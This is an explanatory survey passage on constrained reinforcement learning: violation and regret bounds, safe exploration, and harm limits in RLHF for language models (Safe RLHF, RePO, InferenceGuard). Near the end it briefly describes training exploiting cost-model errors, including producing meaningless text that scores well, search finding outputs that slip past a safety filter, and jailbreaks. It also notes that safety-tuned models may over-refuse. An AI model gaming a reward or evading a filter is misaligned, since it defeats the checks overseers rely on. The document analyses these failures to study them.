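Violation without cancellation = Σ_k max(0, J_c(π_k) − d)

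Suppose the limit is 1 and the policies' expected costs alternate between 0 and 2 for 100 episodes. The signed total violation is zero, because each safe episode cancels an unsafe one. Counting only the amounts above the limit gives 50, since fifty policies each exceeded it by 1.

The same behaviour can also go undetected in the regret. In the corridor example, a robot that alternates between always taking the corridor and always taking the detour earns 8 on average, as much as the best policy under a limit of 0.1. Its regret is therefore zero, although it breaks the limit in every second episode. For this reason, theorists often count only the positive terms in the regret too.

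For a per-step limit ξ, the sum runs over the H steps of each episode and uses the states and actions that actually occurred:

Step-wise violation = Σ_k Σ_h max(0, c(s_h, a_h) − ξ)

A learner makes progress if these totals grow more slowly than the number of episodes. For example, ignoring constants, a total violation of order √K is about 100 after 10,000 episodes and 1,000 after a million, so the average per episode falls from 0.01 to 0.001. If episodes under the limit cannot cancel out violations in other episodes, the total also bounds how many episodes can exceed the limit by a given amount. With a total of 100 after 10,000 episodes, at most 1,000 of the policies can have exceeded the limit by 0.1 or more.

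### Trying first and correcting later

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) analyses optimistic learners, which lower their cost estimates by a margin for uncertainty and so treat a policy as safe until the data show otherwise. These learners explore quickly but often break the limit at first.

Two of the four algorithms by Efroni and colleagues solve a linear program before every episode, and both have regret and violation of order √K without cancellation. The other two adjust a Lagrange multiplier, which takes much less computation, but Efroni and colleagues could bound only their signed totals, in which positive and negative terms cancel. They left open whether a Lagrangian method could do better. The difficulty is that the multiplier oscillates, and a policy whose cost swings above and below the limit has a small signed total but a large total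 without cancellation.

Müller and colleagues gave the first positive answer for an efficient method of this kind. They added an entropy bonus and a penalty on the multiplier, as Ding and colleagues had done in 2023 to make the last policy converge. Their bound on regret and violation, both without cancellation, is of order K^0.93, which grows only slightly more slowly than K. The average K^0.93/K is still 0.38 after a million episodes and takes about 200 trillion episodes to fall to 0.1.

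In simulation, the method did better than its bound. Müller and colleagues tested it and the ordinary Lagrangian method on a small, randomly generated problem with five states, five actions and five steps, in which high reward tended to go with breaking the constraint. The ordinary method kept violating the limit throughout the run, and a higher learning rate made it oscillate faster without making the swings smaller. The modified method's oscillations died down. Müller and colleagues chose its settings by experiment, because the benefit would have taken many more episodes to appear with the settings from their theorem.

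Later that year, *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) reduced the bound to order √K. Its algorithm switches the multiplier between two values instead of adjusting it gradually. The multiplier is zero if the optimistic cost estimate is within the limit and (L + 1)/ρ otherwise, where L is the number of steps and ρ is the largest margin by which any policy can meet the limit. In the corridor example, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, so the multiplier is either 0 or 20. With rewards rescaled to 1 and 0.6, the critical value is 2, so a multiplier of 20 discourages the corridor very strongly. The designer has to know ρ in advance, which Müller and colleagues' algorithm does not require.

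### Acting on a pessimistic cost estimate

All these learners break the limit early on. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, showed that an agent can avoid this if it starts with a policy whose expected cost c_0 is known and strictly below the limit d. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, is optimistic about reward but pessimistic about cost. Before each episode it does the following:

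1. It estimates the rewards, costs and transition probabilities from earlier episodes.
2. It raises every reward and cost estimate by a margin that shrinks as the agent gathers data. After N visits to a state-action pair, the margin is proportional to 1/√N.
3. If the pessimistic cost of the known safe policy is still at or above (d + c_0)/2, the agent uses that policy again.
4. Otherwise, it solves a linear program to find the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is at most d, and runs that policy for one episode.

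Since the pessimistic estimates very likely exceed the true costs, a policy that passes step 4 very likely meets the limit. Optimism about reward leads the agent to use its cost allowance on actions it knows little about.

The corridor example shows how slow this can be. Suppose the robot knows that the detour is safe, the limit is 0.1, and the designer wants 95% confidence over a million episodes. The formula from Liu and colleagues sets the margin at about 9/√N after N trips along a route. The robot has to take the detour about 32,400 times before the detour's pessimistic cost falls below 0.05. The margin for the untried corridor is still 9 at that point, so the robot may try it in only about one episode in 180. After 10,000 corridor trips, the robot's pessimistic estimate of the corridor's cost is about 0.29, and it may use the corridor in at most 34% of episodes, while the best policy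 uses it in half.

The regret bound for OptPess-LP grows as √K and is proportional to 1/(d − c_0). Halving the gap between the limit d and the known policy's expected cost c_0 doubles the bound, because the agent has less room to explore. Since the agent uses only policies that meet the limit, no episode can have a higher expected reward than π* and offset the regret from other episodes.

Liu and colleagues also considered an agent that knows a strictly safe policy exists and knows its cost, but doesn't know the policy itself. Their second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, tightens the cost limit by an amount that starts large and shrinks over time. It keeps the total violation below a constant, however many episodes there are. But this total is signed, so costs below the limit in later episodes can offset costs above it in earlier ones, and the constant doesn't limit the number of unsafe episodes.

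Later work relies less on the safe policy. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) covers problems in which rewards, costs and transitions are linear in known features. It also achieves zero violation in every episode, and the number of times the agent has to fall back on the known safe policy grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes, K. If that number were exactly proportional to log K, a million episodes would need only 1.5 times as many fallbacks as 10,000.

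*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) extends pessimistic cost estimates to tasks with several rewards, such as speed and energy efficiency for a delivery robot. A policy may be the best compromise among safe policies even though an unsafe policy does better on both rewards, so the designer can't find the best safe trade-offs by ignoring the cost limit and then deleting the unsafe policies. The paper's algorithm compares each reward with the best value any safe policy could achieve, and mainly tries to reduce the largest weighted shortfall.

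If the agent starts with a strictly safe policy and knows that policy's costs, every policy that Li and colleagues' algorithm runs meets the limit with high probability. The algorithm then averages these policies' visits. Expected cost is linear in visits, so the averaged policy is also safe, and its shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. A second version explores before anyone has specified the weights, then computes a safe policy for any weights without further trials. If the agent knows a safe policy but not its costs, it can estimate them conservatively and still have zero violation. If it knows neither, it must first find a safe policy, and the guarantee is only that total violation stays below a constant.

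If only the deployed policy has to be safe, the question is how many episodes the learner needs to find it. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) shows that, in a problem with S states, A actions and H steps, the learner needs about SAH³/ε² episodes to find a policy that is within ε of the best reward and exceeds the limit by at most ε. If the policy must not exceed the limit at all, the learner needs about SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes, where ζ measures how much room the limit leaves. With H = 10 and ζ = 0.5, that is 400 times as many, ignoring constants and logarithms.

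### Expanding outward from known safe actions

Under a per-step limit, the agent can't make a risky experiment acceptable by doing it rarely. It has to stay within the region it can already prove safe and expand that region gradually.

Suppose the cost of a turn is 0.2 + g·s, where s is how sharply a vehicle turns, and the limit is 0.5. The agent knows that driving straight is safe and that g is at most 3, but not the exact value of g, so it can safely start with any turn up to s = 0.1. If each measurement of the cost has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the agent can estimate g to within 0.5, with about 95% confidence, after sixteen turns at s = 0.1. If the estimate is 1, then g is at most 1.5, and the vehicle can turn up to s = 0.2. About a hundred more measurements at s = 0.2 reduce the margin of error in g to 0.1 and extend the permitted turn to about s = 0.27. If g is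 actually 1, the sharpest safe turn is s = 0.3.

Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, apply this idea to tasks with many steps, where a turn that is safe in itself may lead to a state with no safe way on. Their algorithm, LSVI-NEW, starts from a "seed", a known policy with all the states and transitions it can produce, every one of them safe. It then works as follows:

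1. The agent stays inside the seed for an initial batch of episodes to collect data.
2. It estimates the cost of every possible transition and adds a margin for uncertainty.
3. Starting from the last step and working backwards, it keeps only the actions whose possible transitions all have pessimistic costs within the limit and all lead to states it has kept. A state with no such action is dropped.
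4. Among the remaining actions, it takes the one with the highest optimistic reward estimate.
5. After the episode, it updates its estimates. As the margins shrink, it can keep more states and actions.

Step 3 repeats the backward calculation that finds the feasible set, but uses upper bounds on the costs instead of their true values. This makes the agent so cautious that the usual optimistic reward estimates alone would not make it explore. A useful action may stay forbidden because the agent has too little data about a much later step. Shi and colleagues therefore add bonuses that draw the agent towards transitions it is uncertain about and towards parts of the task, earlier or later, that it has rarely visited.

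The agent must also know in advance which states can follow each action, but it doesn't need to know how likely each state is. If it wrongly believes that an action could lead to a crash, it will never take that action, and it will lose reward in every episode if the action is part of the best policy. If it overlooks a crash that can follow an action, it will take the action and sometimes crash.

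With high probability, LSVI-NEW keeps every step within the limit and has regret of order √K. But it makes strong assumptions. Costs must be linear in known features, and, as Xiong and colleagues point out, the agent must be able to change its actions continuously. A vehicle, for example, can learn about a slightly larger turn by making a small one. The method does not apply to tabular problems, where states and actions are separate and there are no intermediate actions between a safe one and an untried one.

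### Exploring without a known safe action

An agent with no safe starting point can only limit how many violations it commits while learning to avoid them. Xiong and colleagues' algorithm, SUCBVI, begins by treating every state and action as safe. It subtracts a margin from each state's estimated cost, whereas pessimistic methods add one, and it records which states have followed each action. Before each episode, it works backwards from the states that still look unsafe to find other states from which the agent can't be sure of avoiding them. It then seeks reward using actions that avoid both groups.

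With S states and T steps in total, the step-wise violation is of order √(ST). Ignoring constants, 100 states and 100,000 steps give a total violation of about 3,200, or 0.03 per step. After 10 million steps, the average falls to about 0.003 per step. Xiong and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on the order √(ST) in the worst case. However, if every unsafe state exceeds the limit by a clear margin, the total violation stops growing with T, apart from logarithmic factors.

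Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, argue that an agent without prior knowledge should explore aggressively at the beginning. An early trial of a dangerous action costs one violation and can prevent many later ones. Their algorithm, LSVI-AE, chooses the action that maximises

Q(s, a) − Z · max(0, ĝ(s, a))

Here Q is an optimistic estimate of future reward, ĝ is an optimistic estimate of how far the action exceeds the limit, and Z is a penalty factor that never decreases. Suppose one action has Q = 10 and exceeds the limit by an estimated 0.1, while a safe action has Q = 6. At Z = 30 the first action scores 7, so the agent tries it, but at Z = 50 it scores only 5, so the agent takes the safe one.

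In Lagrangian methods with a limit of zero, the multiplier can never fall, which can leave the policy permanently overcautious. Here the penalty applies only to the estimated excess, so an action that the agent estimates to be within the limit has no penalty, however large Z has become. LSVI-AE has regret and step-wise violation of order √K, but Wei and colleagues assume that every state has at least one safe action, which is not true of the braking vehicle once it is too close to the wall.

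Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, require only that some safe policy exists from the starting state. Their algorithm, SVAE, also eliminates unsafe actions as it learns, and its violation is of order √K in the worst case. They observe that a safety limit can make the rest of the learning easier. For example, if the only unpredictable routes through a building are unsafe, a robot that rules them out no longer has to average over their random outcomes. When rewards and returns under safe policies do not vary, regret grows only as a power of log K. Identifying the unsafe actions remains difficult, especially when they exceed the limit slightly or rarely lead to danger.

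These bounds describe growth over very long runs. The violation bound for SVAE includes a fixed term of order S²AH². With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, this term is 4 million, ignoring constants. The excess at each step is at most 1, so no agent can accumulate more than 4 million in 400,000 episodes. The bound therefore gives no information about how safely the agent behaves during those episodes.

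### The results side by side

The table shows only how the totals grow with K and leaves out logarithms and other factors. "Room to spare" means an expected cost strictly below the limit.

| Method | Limit | What the result assumes | Regret | Violation during learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear programs | Expected | Some policy meets the limit | √K | √K, no cancellation |
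| Efroni and colleagues, Lagrangian | Expected | Some policy has room to spare | √K | √K, signed |
| Müller and colleagues | Expected | Some policy has room to spare | K^0.93 | K^0.93, no cancellation |
| Stradi and colleagues | Expected | The largest possible margin is known | √K | √K, no cancellation |
| Liu and colleagues, OptPess-LP | Expected | A policy with room to spare is known | √K | Zero |
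| Liu and colleagues, OptPess-PrimalDual | Expected | Only the cost of such a policy is known | √K | Constant, signed |
| Li and colleagues | Expected, per episode or per step | A policy with room to spare and its costs are known | Final policy's shortfall is 1/√K | Zero |
| Shi and colleagues, LSVI-NEW | Per step | Safe seed, possible next states, linear features | √K | Zero |
| Xiong and colleagues, SUCBVI | Per step | Some policy is safe from the start | √K | √K, no cancellation |
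| Wei and colleagues, LSVI-AE | Per step | Every state has a safe action, linear rewards and transitions | √K | √K, no cancellation |
| Zuo and colleagues, SVAE | Per step | Some policy is safe from the start | √K at worst | √K at worst, no cancellation |

Each method with zero violation requires the designer to supply something safe at the start.

### Zero expected violation and zero violations in fact

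"Zero violation" in these theorems does not always mean that nothing goes wrong. Liu and colleagues define it as

P(J_c(π_k) ≤ d for every k) ≥ 1 − δ

so the guarantee concerns the expected cost of each policy. Under a limit of 0.1, the robot that tosses a coin in front of the corridor has zero violation by this definition, yet it causes about 1,000 violations in 10,000 episodes.

Setting d to zero to ban violations doesn't fix this, because the method needs a starting policy whose expected cost is strictly below d. No such policy exists when d is zero, so Slater's condition fails and the factor 1/(d − c_0) in the regret bound has no finite value.

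Li and colleagues' "stepwise" limit applies to the expected cost at a particular step. This is formulation 4 in Wachi and colleagues' list. When the robot made ten crossings, that formulation still allowed a violation in about 65% of episodes.

The limits in the other per-step papers are stricter, because they apply to each state and action that the agent encounters. But Shi, Xiong, Wei, Zuo and their co-authors all assume that the agent observes a noisy cost, and they too compare the mean cost with the limit. This makes sense if the noise comes from a sensor, because a thermometer that reads 1 degree too high does not overheat the machine. But if the observed cost is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, the harm itself is random. An action that causes a crash in 5% of trials then counts as safe under a limit of 0.1, and only a limit of zero rules out crashes.

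The theorem separately allows a probability δ that the agent's margins of error turn out to be too small at some point during learning. If a company trains 1,000 robots independently with δ = 0.01, about ten of them could break the limit, and the theorem doesn't bound how badly.

### Detecting dangerous actions after a few trials

When some damage is unavoidable, the designer can still limit how much the agent incurs. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) argue that finding out which actions are safe is easier than finding out which is best. They first consider an agent that repeatedly chooses from K actions, where action a causes damage with probability μ_a. An action is safe only if μ_a = 0.

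Their "Flawless Inspector" tries actions and permanently discards each one the first time it causes damage. It never discards a safe action. They define exposure as the number of times the agent takes an unsafe action, whether or not damage follows, and prove that

E[exposure] ≤ Σ 1/μ_a, summed over the unsafe actions

Suppose there are ten actions and two of them are unsafe, with damage probabilities of 0.2 and 0.01. The expected number of trials of unsafe actions is at most 5 + 100 = 105, however long the agent continues. The agent suffers damage at most twice, once for each unsafe action. If it chooses uniformly among the remaining actions, it finds both unsafe ones within about 1,080 trials on average. By contrast, the regret of an agent seeking the best action generally keeps growing.

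The agent can't tell when it has finished unless it knows how small a nonzero damage probability can be. If an action has caused no damage in 1,000 trials, a damage rate of up to about 0.3% is still plausible. The limit of two damaging events is also of little use if one such event destroys the robot.

If the designer tolerates a damage rate of up to μ, one damaging trial is no longer enough to discard an action. Castellano and colleagues then use a sequential test, which compares how well two rates explain the results so far. Suppose these are the tolerated rate, 0.1, and a lower rate, 0.05. Each damaging trial adds ln(0.1/0.05), or about 0.69, to the action's score, and each harmless trial subtracts about 0.05. If the agent discards an action when its score reaches 3, an action with a true rate of at most 0.05 has at most about a 5% chance of ever being discarded. The corridor, with a rate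 of 0.2, would be discarded after roughly 31 to 39 trips on average, six to eight of them damaging. A higher threshold lowers the chance of discarding safe actions, but the agent then tries unsafe actions more times before discarding them.

In tasks with several steps, damage may come long after the action that made it unavoidable. The agent then has to work backwards from the damage to that action, as in the earlier "Assured RL" algorithm. Castellano and colleagues show that this also takes a finite number of steps on average, but the longer the delay, the more exposure the agent needs.

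## Which kind of limit is used in training language models?

Most published methods that train a language model under an explicit limit on harm use an expected-cost limit. This limit applies to the average harm score over many prompts and responses, so very safe answers to some prompts can offset harmful answers to others. A few newer methods aim to keep every response within a limit. In tests on models with no earlier safety training, 4% to 9% of responses still exceeded that limit.

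### How human comparisons become a reward

A language model writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In the terms of reinforcement learning, the prompt is the starting state, each token is an action, and a complete response is an episode. Developers commonly tune such models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, describe in three stages:

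1. The model learns to imitate good example responses.
2. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred response higher.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher.

The usual reward model assumes that the chance of a person preferring one response to another is 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ is the first response's score minus the second's. People should therefore prefer a response that scores 2 points higher in 88% of comparisons. Training only to raise the score tends to make responses worse, so the third stage also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the first stage's model.

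Standard RLHF generally trains a single reward model on both helpfulness and harmlessness. This sets no limit on harm, so a harmful response can still earn a high reward if it is helpful enough. Chittepu and colleagues note that models tuned mainly for safety may refuse too often, while those tuned mainly for helpfulness may produce unsafe text.

### A learned cost with an average limit

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated helpfulness from harmlessness. Crowdworkers labelled each response as safe or harmful, using 14 categories of harm, and then ranked responses separately for each aim. When a prompt asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.

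The helpfulness rankings train a reward model R, and the harmlessness rankings and labels train a cost model C. Training pushes C's scores above zero for harmful responses and below zero for harmless ones. A score of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance that the response is harmful, and a score of −2 to a 12% chance.

Dai and colleagues first state their goal as a limit on every response:

maximise E[R(x, y)], subject to C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y

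"Safe RLHF" aims for a hard limit on the cost of every response. It describes this as difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so it trains with PPO-Lagrangian under a soft limit, E[C(x, y)] ≤ d, which applies to the average cost over prompts and responses.

In 2023, researchers applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, an early open model with 7 billion parameters. From the second round on, they also attacked the model to find prompts that still led to harm. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% for the final model, Beaver-v3. Human raters also found Beaver-v3 more helpful. Seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100 all gave a worse balance of helpfulness and harmlessness than the adjusted multiplier. Harmful responses can therefore become much less common under an average limit, though some remain.

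Later methods mostly kept the limit on average cost. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same kind of training to models that also take images. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates text. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) still described the limit on expected harmfulness as the standard objective for constrained RLHF.

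### Three strengths of limit

A limit on harm can apply to the average over all prompts, to the average over responses to each prompt, or to every response. Suppose 90% of prompts are harmless questions, which the model answers with a cost of −4. The other 10% ask for dangerous help, where a refusal has a cost of −6 and a harmful answer has a cost of 10. The three limits then allow very different behaviour:

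| Limit | Condition | Largest share of dangerous requests the model may answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all prompts | E[C(x, y)] ≤ 0 over prompts and responses | 100% |
| Average for each prompt | E[C(x, y)] ≤ 0 over responses, for every prompt x | 37.5% |
| Every response | C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every x and y | 0% |

A model that answers every dangerous request has an average cost of 0.9 × (−4) + 0.1 × 10 = −2.6, which is well within the first limit. It would exceed the limit only if dangerous requests made up more than about 29% of prompts, so the limit's strictness depends on which prompts the developers collect.

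Under the second limit, answers to harmless questions can no longer offset harmful answers, but refusals of the same prompt still can. If the model answers a dangerous request 37.5% of the time, its average cost for that prompt is 0.375 × 10 − 0.625 × 6 = 0. A user who asks three times has a 76% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

Lowering the average limit does not reliably solve the problem. At a limit of −4.2, the model in the example has to refuse every dangerous request. But if training can also make its answers to harmless questions overly cautious, with a cost of −6, the model can answer every dangerous request and still meet the limit, with an average of −4.4.

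Peng, Guo and colleagues call this form of cancellation "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). They demonstrated it with a model whose average cost was below the limit even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make the model safer, because it already met that limit.

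### Penalising only the harmful responses

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), proposed by Peng and colleagues, replaces each cost C with max(C, 0). If the responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5, the ordinary average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero. RePO changes the costs to 0 and 5, so the average is 2.5, which exceeds the limit. Since no cost can be negative, limiting the average to zero is again equivalent to a hard constraint.

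During training, RePO divides each batch of responses into two groups. It adjusts the model to make the safe responses more helpful, regardless of how far below zero their costs are. For the unsafe responses, it also subtracts a penalty of λ times the cost objective. After each batch, λ rises in proportion to the average of max(C, 0), and never falls. The proof that this solves the hard problem lets λ grow without bound, but Peng and colleagues cap it to keep training under control, so the method they tested uses a large but finite penalty.

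The RePO experiments used Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B, trained on prompts from a public dataset described in *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024). They compared RePO with two methods that use an average limit, Safe RLHF and SACPO. SACPO, from *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024), trains for safety and helpfulness one after the other.

| Model | Method | Change in helpfulness score | Average cost | Responses with cost ≤ 0 | Safe according to GPT-4 |
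|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Before training | – | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 81% | 60% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Before training | – | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 54% | 25% |
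| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

With Safe RLHF, Llama3.2-3B had an average cost almost 7 points below zero, but 23% of its responses had a positive cost. Responses with negative costs cancelled these out in the average. SACPO produced the largest gain in helpfulness on that model but did not meet even the average limit.

RePO had the highest safety rates on both models when scored by the cost model, and GPT-4's evaluation also ranked it safest. Peng and colleagues attribute the gain over Safe RLHF to the cut-off at zero. That conclusion is less certain for Alpaca-7B, where the baselines included models already released by other teams, which may have used different training settings. Some of RePO's responses still missed the limit, with a positive cost for about one in 25 on Alpaca-7B and about one in 12 on Llama3.2-3B.

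### Tracking a budget while the model writes

Developers can also enforce a limit while the model is writing, without retraining it. In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) give each response a safety budget and subtract costs from it as the text grows. They adapt the state augmentation used in Sauté RL, including its penalty for exceeding the budget.

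Their method, InferenceGuard, writes a response in blocks of 32 tokens:

1. The language model proposes many continuations, 128 or 512 in the tests.
2. A small network, trained on earlier responses, predicts for each continuation whether any budget will be left at the end and how good the finished response will be.
3. The search gives a large penalty to continuations that it expects to exceed the budget, keeps the best quarter, and extends them.
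4. If no continuation looks safe, the search tries again without the tokens that it sampled at the same positions in the failed attempt.

Ji and colleagues prove that the best policy for the problem with an infinite penalty stays within the budget with probability one if its expected cost is finite. The theorem is therefore useful only if some policy can stay within the budget. As in Sauté RL, the costs must also be non-negative. The tests used the cost model from Safe RLHF, which was trained to give harmless responses negative scores. Those scores would have to be cut off at zero or shifted before the theorem could apply.

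The theorem's guarantee does not apply to the search, which uses a finite penalty and a learned prediction and considers only a limited number of continuations. If the last permitted attempt also fails, the search continues with the candidates it has, so it can return a response that is over budget.

In tests on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts with a budget of 10, 91.04% of responses stayed within the budget when the underlying model was Alpaca-7B, and 100% did with Beaver-v3, which had already been trained with Safe RLHF. The test set has 3,400 prompts, so a perfect score on all of them would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about one in 1,100. Search methods that subtracted a fixed multiple of the cost had reasonable average costs but kept fewer responses within the budget.

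These rates are not comparable with those for RePO, because Peng and colleagues count any positive cost as unsafe, while a response with a total cost of 5 is within Ji and colleagues' budget. The highest costs under InferenceGuard were just below 10, as expected from a method that optimizes reward under a budget.

### More confidence in the average

Other work keeps the average limit and makes it more certain that the model meets it. Chittepu and colleagues set aside some prompts for a final safety test. They calculate an upper bound on the average cost:

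U = C̄ + t · s / √m

Here C̄ is the average cost in the test, s is the standard deviation, m is the number of responses, and t depends on the required confidence. If U is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of the model. The chance that it returns a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is therefore at most a chosen δ, apart from the approximation in the statistical test. During training, the algorithm uses a stricter limit so that the model is more likely to pass.

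Suppose the limit is zero and 1,000 responses have an average cost of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 8. With 95% confidence, U is about −0.08 and the model passes. With only 400 responses and the same average and standard deviation, U is about 0.16 and the model fails. Passing is strong evidence that the average cost is below the limit, but if the costs follow a normal distribution, about 48% of the passing model's responses still have a positive cost.

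*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to training. Every version of the model that its algorithm runs must meet the average limit, including slightly altered versions used only to test which changes help. The algorithm adds η ln(m) to the helpfulness objective, where m is the margin by which the model meets the limit and η is a small constant. This term pushes the model away from the limit with a strength proportional to η/m. With η = 0.01, η/m is 0.02 at a margin of 0.5 and 1 at a margin of 0.01.

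The algorithm estimates the margin from people's yes-or-no judgments of whether responses are safe, subtracts an allowance for error, and limits each update so that it uses at most half of the remaining margin. Like the pessimistic methods for robots, it must start from a model that already meets the limit by some margin. All versions of the model then meet the limit with high probability if the theorem's other assumptions hold.

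Chen and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, adjusting only eight parameters and simulating the judges. In three training runs, none of the method's versions broke the average limit, while 43.5% of a primal-dual method's versions did. However, the primal-dual method raised the helpfulness score more, from 2.39 to 2.94, compared with 2.74 for the method being tested.

The number of judgments required is a serious obstacle. The test used 300 updates, with 256 simulated judges for each question, or roughly 157 million judgments per run. In the theorem, the leading term in the number of judgments grows as 1/ε⁸, where ε sets how close the final model comes to the best possible reward. Making ε ten times smaller therefore takes about 100 million times as many judgments.

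### Why a strict limit on the score is not a strict limit on harm

None of these methods can guarantee that a language model never produces a harmful response. One reason is that a language model is a softmax policy, so training can make harmful responses rarer but cannot reduce their probability to zero. If the chance of a harmful response is one in a million per prompt and the model answers 10 million prompts a day, it gives about ten harmful responses a day.

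An output filter can enforce a hard limit on the cost score by checking the finished text and returning a fixed refusal if the score is above zero. The probability of a high-scoring response is then exactly zero, but the score is only an estimate of harm. Dai and colleagues recommend adding checks before and after the model responds. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) also rejects some outputs, which lets it control the expected risk of a model that would otherwise be unsafe.

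Dai and colleagues compared all their training rounds using a cost model that classified 85.83% of test responses correctly as safe or harmful. Suppose a filter misclassifies 14% of harmful responses and 14% of harmless ones, and 10% of a model's responses are harmful. Harmful responses that pass the filter then make up 1.4% of all responses, and harmless ones that pass make up 77.4%. About 1.8% of the responses that reach users are therefore harmful, although all of them meet the limit on the score. The filter also blocks about one in seven harmless responses.

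Such errors are more likely to matter when a system searches for a response that passes the filter. If a model proposes ten harmful responses and the filter independently misses each one with 14% probability, there is a 78% chance that at least one passes. Training can exploit errors similarly, because it makes responses with good scores more likely even when the scores are wrong. Peng and colleagues had to choose the scales of their reward and cost objectives carefully, partly to stop the model from producing meaningless text that the learned models might score well.

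The zero point of a cost model's scores can also be arbitrary. Dai and colleagues use safety labels to place it between harmful and harmless responses, but Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model only on comparisons. Adding 5 to every score would fit those comparisons equally well, because the differences between scores would stay the same. A limit of zero on such a score therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed level of harm, even if the language model meets it with high confidence.

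Chen and colleagues' algorithm asks people directly instead of using a learned cost model, although their test simulated the answers with the Beaver cost model. People also disagree about harm. Crowdworkers in Dai and colleagues' data agreed with one another on safety only 66.53% of the time.

The tests of RePO, InferenceGuard and Chen and colleagues' algorithm all came from the teams that proposed them and used PKU-SafeRLHF prompts and cost models from the Safe RLHF project. These tests provide little evidence about deliberate attacks, in which a user searches for the prompts that the cost model handles worst. Ji and colleagues leave open whether their guarantee would hold against such jailbreaks.
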